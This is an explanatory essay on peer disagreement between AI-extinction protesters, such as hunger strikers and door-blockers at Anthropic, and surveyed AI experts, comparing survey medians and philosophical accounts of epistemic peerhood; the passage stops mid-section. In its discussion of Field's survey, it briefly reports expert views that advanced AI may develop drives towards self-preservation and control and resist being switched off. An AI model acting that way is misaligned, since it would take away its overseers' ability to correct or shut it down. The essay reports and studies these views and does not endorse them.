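# Peer disagreement and protest against AI: acting on extinction estimates far above the expert median

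## The protesters, the experts and the gap between their estimates

Since 2023 a small protest movement has campaigned against the companies that build the most capable AI systems, arguing that these systems could kill everyone. Its members lobby and march. Some have gone on hunger strike, and some have blocked office doors until the police arrested them. Most surveyed AI experts, however, give human extinction from AI a low probability. Philosophers call this kind of conflict peer disagreement, and ask how a person should respond on learning that others, who may be just as well placed to judge, have considered the same question and reached a different answer. Protesters also face a practical version of the problem, because they act on their opinion, sometimes in ways that burden people who think they are wrong.

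### A hunger strike and a blockade

Elliot Callender began posting daily updates on 23 November 2026 from a hunger strike outside the San Francisco headquarters of Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, according to *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026). Callender, who is 22, was on his tenth day without food on 2 December, according to *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026). He wants Anthropic to stop work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, which then builds its own successor.

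Any one of eight events would end the strike, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). Anthropic could meet one condition itself by putting a warning on all its products under the heading "AI might kill everyone". Callender would also leave if any of three much more demanding conditions were met. The company could end all AI research and training and put at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty, governments could ratify a treaty halting AI development, or California or the federal government could use executive powers to halt recursive self-improvement domestically. The remaining four are a decline in his health past limits he has set, a better use for his time, a collapse of civil infrastructure lasting more than 72 hours, and a credible new theory of how agents make decisions.

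The heading he asks for contains the word "might", so someone who put the chance of extinction at 5% could endorse it, and perhaps so could someone who put it at 1%. TechSpot points out that Anthropic itself warned investors of the possibility in the prospectus for its stock market flotation. So the company and the man outside its door agree that the danger exists. They disagree about what they should do about it, and may or may not disagree about its size.

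Four days before the strike began, on the day Anthropic's shares started trading, more than 100 people demonstrated at the same building. *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) reports that police handcuffed at least four of them for blocking the front doors. One was Guido Reichstadter, who had fasted outside the same offices for 30 days in September 2025. According to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026), the crowd included Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had resigned in September, and David Krueger, a professor of AI at the University of Montreal, who gave a speech. The protesters' worries ranged from a possible financial bubble in AI to companies using powerful models they cannot control.

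Callender bears most of the burden of his own fast, whereas people who block a lobby usually break the law and put some of the burden on employees and visitors who never agreed to it.

### Stop AI, PauseAI and the law

Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner founded the group Stop AI in 2024. Both had been involved in PauseAI, an older organisation that Joep Meindertsma started in Utrecht in May 2023 and that now has chapters in several countries. They split from it over tactics. Goldman (2026) recounts in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that the two wanted civil disobedience, meaning open, nonviolent lawbreaking intended to change a law, a policy or an institution's conduct. PauseAI rejects it. "I kicked them out," said Holly Elmore, who leads the separate American organisation PauseAI US and describes her own work as "democratic change through democratic means".

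PauseAI's code of conduct prohibits violence and requires members to obey the law, according to Morgan (2026), who spent time with Stop AI's organisers for the magazine UnHerd. Stop AI's members have blocked the entrances of office buildings and chained doors shut. They want a permanent international ban on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and on anything more capable. When prosecutors charged some of them over protests at the headquarters of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, the group welcomed the trial as the first in which a jury would hear about the threat of extinction. Morgan writes that Reichstadter left Stop AI in August 2025 amid internal disputes, but Goldman quotes the group as saying it removed him.

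PauseAI and Stop AI both warn of extinction. PauseAI wants to halt what it calls "dangerous frontier AI", and Stop AI wants a ban. They disagree about which actions are acceptable for someone who believes the warning, so a high estimate of the danger does not by itself determine the choice of tactics. Pho describes a similar gap in the wider AI safety movement between the urgency people express and their openness to drastic measures.

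Both organisations condemn violence and have had to say so publicly. Stop AI expelled Kirchner in November 2025 after he allegedly struck Matthew Hall, another of its leaders. Hall says Kirchner told him that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Kirchner then disappeared. In April 2026 a man allegedly tried to firebomb the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The suspect had posted on PauseAI's public chat server and briefly on Stop AI's forum, though both groups say he was never a member. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the movement, told Goldman that people who keep announcing imminent extinction should not be surprised when a follower turns to extreme acts. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, answered that it is a mistake to lump campaigners for a pause or regulation together with people who want to destroy technology by force.

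Not everyone joins these protests because of an extinction estimate. Wynd Kaufmyn, a member of Stop AI's leadership council, told Morgan that the trouble with AI comes from corporations running the world, and that for her the campaign is about being "anti-establishment". The group now talks about surveillance, autonomous weapons and lost jobs alongside extinction. The disagreement with surveyed experts about extinction matters for protesters whose case rests on extinction being likely, but not for someone who blocks a door over job losses.

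### How likely do the activists think extinction is?

A credence is a person's degree of confidence in a claim, written as a probability from 0 to 1, so 0.9 means 90%. A person's extinction estimate is her credence that AI will cause human extinction.

Activists rarely put a number on their extinction estimates in public. Neither Davis nor TechSpot reports one for Callender. In Morgan's long profile, Reichstadter says that AI systems could become "powerful enough, even without consciousness, to control the world", but he gives no figure. Michaël Trazzi fasted outside Google DeepMind's London offices in 2025 and helped to organise a march on Anthropic in March 2026. Futurism quotes him telling reporters that AI able to improve itself "could be a danger to the human race, especially human extinction", again without a probability. Goldman's article has no figure for Elmore or Meindertsma, though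 it mentions a documentary in which Elmore holds up a sign reading "Humanity can't survive smarter-than-human AI". Taken literally, the sign expresses near-certainty about what would follow if someone built such a system, but not how likely that is to happen.

Stop AI's slogans sound more like estimates, but they don't show how likely a protester thinks extinction is. One banner read "AI Will Kill Us All", and marchers chanted "Stop AI or We're All Gonna Die". People write banners to be read from across a street, and a person can carry one whether they put the chance of extinction at 95% or 30%.

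Researchers inside the field have given numbers more readily. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at 10%, assuming a future without proper safeguards. CBS News gives the figure as "more than 10%" in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites a higher estimate of about 50%, with no date attached, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. He also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gives 70% within three years, assuming neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown.

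Other well-known estimates concern something broader than extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, cites two. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said in 2023 that he saw a 20% probability of a "catastrophic" outcome, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given 10–25% for something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. That statement gives no probability and is not about extinction. People often quote all of these together as if they answered the same question.

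### What the surveyed experts answered

Describing what "the experts" think in one number requires a summary such as the median or the mean. The median is the middle answer when the answers are ranked, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. Suppose five experts answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%. The median is 5% and the mean is 20%. If the most worried expert had answered 12% instead, the mean would be 6% and the median would still be 5%. The choice between the two makes a large difference for estimates of extinction from AI, because most are low and a few are very high.

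The most recent panel evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project in which the Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly collects forecasts from AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, participants estimated the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's estimates for two scenarios. If progress is slow, and AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant to human workers, the estimates were 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, and AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks, they were 1%, 5% and 10%.

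This question covers any disaster that kills more than a tenth of the world's population, which could still leave more than seven billion people alive. The answers set a rough ceiling on the same experts' extinction estimates. Extinction would also kill more than a tenth of humanity, so a consistent forecaster cannot consider it more likely than the disaster in the question, leaving aside an extinction drawn out over centuries. The experts' median extinction estimate should therefore be at most 2% on the slow path and 10% on the rapid one. LEAP has no single figure for the actual future. To get one, a reader has to decide how likely each path is. The result is 6% if the two paths are equally likely and nothing between them is possible.

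The same experts gave a median probability of 62% to a lesser harm, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The superforecasters' median was 70%.

Attendees at the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and in the study of threats to humanity's survival, gave higher estimates in February 2026, but they were answering a different question. The organisers asked them for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 people who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people said 70% or more. The inclusion of disempowerment, a future in which humans survive but have permanently lost control of events, probably explains a good part of the higher estimates. One respondent put the chance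 of extinction below 10% and saw a significant additional chance of disempowerment. The group was also partly selected for high estimates, because people who think the danger is negligible seldom become leaders in the effort to prevent it.

The usual reference for estimates from a large sample of AI researchers is the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, by Katja Grace and colleagues. They surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, and asked different parts of the sample different versions of a question about extinction risk. In one version they asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, went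 back to the survey data and found that the middle 90% of the answers ran from 0% to 70%. At least one respondent in twenty (66 people or more) therefore gave 70% or higher, and at least as many gave zero.

### The Persuasion Tournament

Unlike the respondents to these surveys, participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had to argue with one another. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters, some of them superforecasters and others experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general. They made individual forecasts first, then worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their numbers over four stages, with prizes for good arguments.

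The institute asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or reduce the world's population below 5,000. Hadshar, in an account written jointly with the institute, reports that the median probability by 2100 was 3% among the 29 AI experts who answered and 0.38% among the 88 superforecasters. For 2050 the medians were 1.1% and 0.03%, and for 2030 they were 0.02% and 0.0001%. The participants also forecast the kind of catastrophe that LEAP later asked about, the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. For that, the experts' median for 2100 was 12% and the superforecasters' was 2.13%. The experts' median for extinction was about a quarter of their median for catastrophe, so it is misleading to quote one figure for the other.

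It will be a long time before anyone can score a forecast for 2100, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted each other's answers and earned more for predicting well. In both groups, the people who did best at this gave lower extinction estimates. Among the top fifth of the AI experts, the median for 2100 was 0.24%, less than a tenth of the median for all the AI experts. That top fifth was only five people, so the result is weak evidence that better judges worry less. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters beat experts at the exercise mainly by predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who had spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

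The most striking result is how little the disagreement changed over those months. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active and despite payments for persuading others, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. This should discourage anyone who hopes that protesters and sceptics would converge if they talked it through.

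How discouraging this result is depends on how well the participants talked. In the discussion beneath the announcement, one participant remembered waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning, and described his teammates as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another doubted that written comment threads could handle such complex questions and had wanted to set up calls. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The gap survived several months of slow written argument between strangers. It is less clear whether it would survive a better conversation, but a later Forecasting Research Institute project, which had people with opposed views work on the question together, gives little reason for optimism. The typical gap between the two sides' estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI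 by 2100 was 22.7 percentage points. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they could find that will be settled by 2030 should narrow that gap by about 1.2 points.

Superforecasters usually gave AI the highest priority among threats to humanity, even though their median extinction estimate was well under 1%. Hadshar reports that the organisers asked both groups how they would divide among these threats an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and a budget of $50 billion starting from nothing. Both groups gave AI the largest share every time, except that superforecasters put nuclear risk first when dividing the $50 billion in the closing survey.

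### Which median is the expert median?

| Survey | Who answered | Outcome they judged | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, Wave 9 (2026) | AI experts | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Summit on Existential Security (2026) | 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, before 2100 | 25% |
| Expert Survey on Progress in AI (2023) | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, no date | 5% |
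| Persuasion Tournament (2022) | 29 AI experts | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors, by 2100 | 3% |
| Persuasion Tournament (2022) | 88 superforecasters | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors, by 2100 | 0.38% |

The highest median in the table is about 65 times the lowest, and no two of the surveys defined the outcome in the same way. Only the tournament asked separately about something close to extinction, and its figures predate the release of ChatGPT. Newer figures exist for catastrophe and for disempowerment. A newspaper that writes "experts put the risk of extinction at 5%" has usually taken the 2023 figure and left out that the question also covered disempowerment.

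The choice of group matters at least as much. On the same definition of catastrophe, the tournament's AI experts gave 12% for 2100 in 2022, while LEAP's experts gave 10% in 2026 even on the assumption of rapid progress and 2% without it. The drop probably reflects who was asked rather than growing reassurance among experts, because the panels contained different people and the tournament had drawn heavily on the effective altruism movement, in which worry about AI is common. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended one of the movement's meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed a far more self-selected group, the audience of a public event at Harvard about the danger. They gave a mean of 50.5% when asked a slightly altered version of the 2023 question before the event began. A protester who often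 attends such events could easily come to think that 50% is the normal view.

The 2023 survey has less of this problem, but still has some. AI Impacts runs the survey, and its *FAQ* defending the method points out that on average 96% of the respondents who saw a question answered it, so worried respondents were not just picking out the alarming questions. But that figure excludes the researchers who ignored the invitation. If people who worry about AI are more willing to fill in a survey about it, the true median for the field is below 5%.

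The form in which people give their answers can also affect their estimates. In a survey of the general public, the Forecasting Research Institute asked some people for the probability of extinction as a percentage and others for odds of the form "1 in so many", with different examples of familiar risks to guide each group. The median answer was 5% with percentages and about 1 in 15 million with odds. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity below the announcement, was surprised by the size of the effect but expected it to be smaller among experts, most of whom already had views on the matter. That is plausible, but nobody had tested it on experts, and an effect a thousand times smaller would still be large.

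Even for one group and one question, a single number leaves out most of what the respondents think. The researchers surveyed in 2023 had a median estimate of 5% and a mean more than three times as high. *An International Agreement* reports that, on a related question in the same survey, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) gives a range of 37.8% to 51.4% for the share of respondents who gave at least 10%. "The typical expert says 5%" and "more than a third of experts say at least 10%" are both fair summaries of that survey, but they give quite different impressions.

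Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with nine in ten of the models between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks their answers probably reflect published polls and other human writing, and warns that they may suggest a consensus that does not exist among people. Experts' own estimates range from 0% to 70%, which a protester should keep in mind when asking a chatbot what experts believe.

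Still, there is a gap between the protesters' rhetoric and the surveys. The median estimate is 25% or lower in every survey of experts described here. When the question was about extinction, alone or combined with disempowerment, only the leaders at the summit had a median above 5%. Someone who thinks extinction is more likely than not is in a minority on any of these measures, though a few dozen of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave answers of 70% or more.

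### A protester at 90% and experts at 5%

The activists' own estimates are mostly unknown, so this example is invented. A protester puts the probability of extinction at 90%. She is sincere, has followed the arguments about AI for some years, and is thinking of joining a blockade. She then learns that the median AI researcher in the 2023 survey answered 5%. Neither estimate specifies a time frame. The gap is 85 percentage points, and it looks larger when expressed as odds, with the protester at 9 to 1 in favor of extinction and the median researcher at 19 to 1 against. If anything, this comparison slightly understates the gap, because the researchers' 5% covers disempowerment as well as extinction, and their median for extinction alone can hardly be higher.

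Now that she knows this, she might keep her 90% because she has examined the arguments and finds the experts' replies weak. She might drop most of the way to 5%, because the experts know more about AI than she does and there are over a thousand of them. Or she might end up somewhere in between. Which response is justified depends on whether the researchers are better judges of this particular question, and on how much weight a person may give to her own reasoning once she knows that capable people reject its conclusion.

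Whether she may act on her estimate is a separate question from whether she may hold it. Being entitled to keep her 90% does not by itself entitle her to block the entrance to a building full of people who put the danger at 5% or zero. Even if she ought to lower her estimate to 5%, she might still be right to protest, because a 5% chance that everyone dies is an enormous risk by any ordinary standard. Deferring to the experts could mean adopting their credence, or acting on it while privately keeping her own. The duty to defer might be weaker, equally strong or stronger when she has to act than when she only has to make up her mind, and the answer may be different for fasting on the pavement and chaining the door shut.

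## Who counts as a peer on the question of AI extinction

How much the researchers' 5% should count against the protester's 90% depends on who is the better judge of extinction risk. Her epistemic peer on a question is someone as likely as she is to judge it correctly. An epistemic superior is more likely to, and an epistemic inferior is less likely to. The comparison applies to one question at a time, so a professor of machine learning may be her superior on how a chatbot works and her inferior on how the city council will vote.

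Croce's *The Epistemology of Disagreement* reports wide agreement that someone worse placed to judge a question should move towards the view of someone better placed. Philosophers still argue about whether to adopt that view outright or only weigh it with other evidence. They are far more divided about how to respond to peers, so it matters whether the researchers are her superiors or her peers.

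### Likelihood peers and conditional peers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Disagreement* (2018) lists eight main factors that affect how well someone can judge a question: cognitive ability, evidence, background knowledge, time spent on the question, distractions, biases, attentiveness and intellectual virtues. Peers need not match on every factor, because someone who has spent years on a question may judge it as well as someone who knows more but has spent only an afternoon on it.

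People are rarely exact equals, and often they have no idea how they compare. In the encyclopedia's analogy, two strangers almost certainly don't weigh the same, but if nobody can tell which is heavier, it makes sense to plan as if they did. Both the encyclopedia and Croce suggest treating a disagreement with someone of unknown standing like one with a peer.

These definitions suit claims that a person either accepts or rejects, but an extinction estimate is a credence. One way to extend them is to score each credence by its squared distance from the outcome, counting extinction as 1 and survival as 0, so that a lower score is better. If AI causes extinction, the protester's 0.9 scores 0.01 and the researcher's 0.05 scores about 0.90. If it does not, she scores 0.81 and he scores 0.0025. Her peer is then someone whose score she should expect to be as good as her own.

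"Expect" is ambiguous, because she can form the expectation before or after she supposes that the two of them disagree. The encyclopedia uses two cases to separate these meanings. In one, a person who is confident that global warming is happening thinks that Taylor, who knows and respects the scientific consensus about as well, is equally likely to judge the matter correctly, which makes Taylor a likelihood peer. But the believer would be more than 95% confident that Taylor was wrong if Taylor turned out to deny global warming. Taylor is therefore not a conditional peer, which is someone who is just as likely to be right on the supposition that the two disagree.

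In the other case, two students, Janice and Danny, take the same mathematics classes and get nearly the same grades. When their homework answers have differed, Janice has been right 40% of the time, Danny has been right 40% of the time, and both have been wrong 20% of the time. Danny then learns that Janice has a different answer to a new problem. Given their record, he has no reason to favour his own answer, so Janice is both his likelihood peer and his conditional peer.

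The protester could think of a machine learning professor as the believer thinks of Taylor. She might respect his judgement in general and still expect that he is the one who is wrong if he says 5%. But the believer's confidence rests on a scientific consensus that Taylor also accepts, and the protester has no such consensus. She also has nothing like Danny's homework record, because nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction, so she has to judge the professor by what he knows.

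### Whose expertise bears on extinction?

An extinction estimate combines judgments about how soon AI will far exceed humans in every relevant area, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be even for such a system to kill every human, and how well society would respond to the danger. Knowledge of machine learning helps most with the timing and the goals. Biologists and military planners know more about how hard it is to kill everyone, and society's response depends on politics.

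In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne describes experts who pass judgement in fields where they lack expertise. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who promoted huge doses of vitamin C as medicine. Ballantyne adds that many questions span several fields, which makes it easy to trespass without noticing. The probability of extinction from AI is one such question, so almost anyone who estimates it trespasses in some field.

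Machine learning researchers know how AI systems work and are well placed to see how quickly they improve. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, argues that this does not make them experts on safety, just as a software developer is not necessarily an expert on cybersecurity. Field (2025) quotes this comparison in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and tried to measure how much the researchers know about AI safety. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) took part. They rated their familiarity with four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning, and their agreement with nine statements about the danger from AI.

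The answers fell into two clusters. Respondents in one saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Respondents in the other saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop drives towards self-preservation and control. People who knew less about safety concepts were less concerned. Among those less familiar with scalable oversight (the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 41% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 15% of those who knew the concept fairly well or well.

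Field infers that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than from disagreement with it. This would greatly help the protester's case, because many of the experts behind the low medians would then be rejecting arguments they had never encountered. But the link between familiarity and scepticism is weak. One of the safety concepts was instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Familiarity with it had a correlation of only −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The influence may also run the other way, with worried people reading more about safety.

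Field's figures for instrumental convergence also conflict. According to the abstract, only 21% of the experts "had heard of" the concept, but in the paper's table, 21% is the share who knew it fairly well or well. The table shows that 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves 37% who knew at least a little about it. People can also know an idea without knowing its name, and 51% of respondents agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced systems.

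AI safety researchers have the best claim to be the protester's superiors on whether AI systems will develop dangerous goals and whether anyone could control them, because they have spent the most time on those questions. Their claim is weaker on politics and biology, and in Field's sample they were slightly less familiar than their colleagues with the harder machine learning concepts. But the sample is weak evidence about them as a group, because they made up 9.3% of respondents, about ten people, and most had come through the Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey. Field's reported averages for them are all multiples of one seventh, so probably only seven of them rated the statements.

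Superforecasters have no special knowledge of AI, but they do have a record of accuracy. The Persuasion Tournament now provides a partial test of how much that record helps with questions about AI. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts had given 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had put at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extrapolated the existing trend.

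People's accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with how much risk they saw by 2100. The superforecasters' record therefore gives little support to their low extinction estimates, and the experts' more accurate forecasts of AI progress give little support to higher ones.

Later forecasts of AI progress have varied in accuracy. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found the median forecast almost exactly right on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills.

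Superforecasters have since moved towards the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports panel members' ratings of AI's likely impact by 2040, given on a ten-point scale in mid-2025 and again nine months later. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Even if the protester was right to think in 2022 that superforecasters underrated AI, that is now a weaker reason to dismiss them.

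That leaves the well-read activists. Activism is no guide to expertise, as the crowd outside Anthropic included a professor and a former Anthropic researcher. But a protester with no technical training may have read about the danger for several years. She has then spent more time on the question and knows the arguments better than a machine learning researcher who has seldom thought about extinction, though he has more background knowledge. Neither is clearly better placed on the question as a whole, so she can reasonably treat him as a peer. It is harder for her to claim equality with a safety researcher who has done the same reading and also runs experiments.

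Deferring to the most worried specialists would not give her 90%. Even among the leaders at the 2026 summit, the median was 25%, and that figure included disempowerment. The tournament also found that the median of many forecasts was substantially more accurate than the typical individual's. So a thousand researchers who are each at most her peers could together be her superior, provided they did not all make the same mistake.

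### Choosing between experts as a novice

The protester has been comparing specialists in subjects she doesn't specialize in herself. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks whether a novice can ever have good reason to trust one expert over another. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree with each, their credentials and standing, their interests and biases, and their track records.

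The experts' arguments rest on claims a novice can't check, but she can watch how they debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, that is some evidence that the first knows more, although Goldman warns that fluent speakers can seem better informed than they are. A protester who finds the experts' replies weak is relying on this kind of evidence. She can learn something from it about the experts who joined the debate, but most of the surveyed researchers never did, and they may not have read the objections they haven't answered.

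Goldman uses simple probability theory to show that counting experts can mislead, although it looks more promising. Suppose an expert is four times as likely to accept a claim if it is true as if it is false, and a novice starts out 10% confident in it. When she learns that the expert accepts it, she should multiply her odds of 1 to 9 by four, which gives 4 to 9, or about 31%. If a second, equally reliable expert reached the same view independently, her odds become 16 to 9, or 64%. But if the second expert believes whatever the first one believes, his agreement adds nothing and she should stay at 31%. The same is true if he follows the first expert only some of the time, as long as he is no more likely to follow when the claim is true than when it is false.

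In *When experts disagree*, Coady agrees that counting heads is often a bad idea but denies that dependent opinions are always worthless. A follower who chose carefully whom to follow would support his view, since the choice is some evidence that the leader is reliable. Even so, Goldman's warning applies to everyone in this dispute. A hundred protesters who took their estimates from the same few writers have not made a hundred independent judgements, and neither have a hundred researchers who picked up a dismissive attitude from their colleagues. A survey total does not show how many people worked the question out for themselves.

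Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because anybody may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse in 2130, but anyone watching that day can see whether it happens. Nobody could confirm a correct extinction forecast this way, because nobody would be left alive. But if humanity survives to 2100, people will be able to see that a prediction of near-certain extinction by that date was a bad one.

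Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that Goldman's criteria are useful, but argues that applying them in any depth takes the very expertise a novice lacks, so a novice who tries is doing something at least as unreliable as trespassing. He would rather give up on the problem and work on improving the public's trust in experts. That is sensible advice where experts largely agree, but it helps the protester less, because the experts she might trust give extinction estimates ranging from near zero to near certainty. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, find that differences between experts account for about half of the variation in their panel's forecasts.

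### Worry that came first and jobs that depend on AI

One reason to discount safety researchers' estimates is that many of them entered the field because they were already worried. If so, a high average estimate among them mostly reflects who joined, rather than what they learned from the research. A survey of theologians on the existence of God would have the same problem. Safety researchers may also face pressure to stay worried, because the importance of their work depends on the danger being real. Goldman notes that a research community competing for money and recognition may habitually exaggerate the strength of its evidence to outsiders, and that outsiders have trouble spotting a bias shared by a whole field.

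People who build AI for a living have a financial interest in it being seen as safe. Goldman cites research on new cancer drugs which found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Someone whose salary and shares depend on AI may sincerely find reasons to think it safe.

Field's survey offers a rough check on how much financial interest explains the industry's scepticism. On a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, industry respondents averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. Academics with no product to sell were much closer to industry than to safety researchers. Industry respondents were also slightly less inclined than academics to say that safety work wastes time. Fewer than 20 people from industry took part, too few to rule out a bias,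 but these answers don't suggest that pay explains most of the scepticism.

Selection into safety research weakens the evidence from a head count, because the people counted had largely made up their minds before they joined the field, but it doesn't affect whether their experiments are sound. Financial interest is more of a reason to doubt reassurance than alarm. When an Anthropic employee publicly gives a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, it is hard to attribute the figure to his shares in the company, though he too may have been worried before he took the job. The protester can't derive the right estimate from either discount or use them to justify ignoring a whole group.

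### Eight weeks of sceptics and worried experts

If the gap came from ignorance of the other side's case, it should shrink when informed people work through the arguments together. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023, shortly after the release of GPT-4, by having people with opposed views work on the question together. According to its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, published in March 2024, the institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 concerned people. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned participants were all experts in relevant fields, whom the institute found through the wider effective altruism community and the staff of Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project.

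For eight weeks, the sceptics and the concerned participants read background material, made forecasts, argued online and talked on video calls. They also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The main question was the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse of population or the economy lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six people who lowered their estimates attributed the change to new attention to the danger from policymakers and the public.

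The participants could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain much of the gap. Judging by the questions they found, different expectations for the years up to 2030 do not explain much of it either. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. The median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with a median answer of 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics. They also estimated the chance of a group of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction and large falls in population or wellbeing. The median was 40% among the concerned and 30% among the sceptics.

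The two groups' dates reflected different starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants began from what humans have done to less intelligent species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics thought a poor guide to the future. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more. Both groups considered it highly informative whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030, a finding that bears directly on peerhood.

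Opponents who collaborate often change their minds little. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars questioned about such projects reported a change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. In the AI project, almost all the sceptics were generalists and all the concerned participants were specialists, and the institute had picked both groups for their opinions. The project therefore cannot show whether specialist knowledge leads to worry, but it does show that intelligent people can understand the argument for a high estimate and keep their own estimates below 1%.

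### When people disagree about everything nearby

Those participants disagreed about much more than one number. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) argues that people who disagree this widely often cannot count each other as peers. Elga uses "peer" in the conditional sense, but requires people to set aside their own reasoning about the disputed question when assessing how good a judge the other person is. Otherwise anyone could rate a critic as a worse judge just because they think the critic is wrong on that question.

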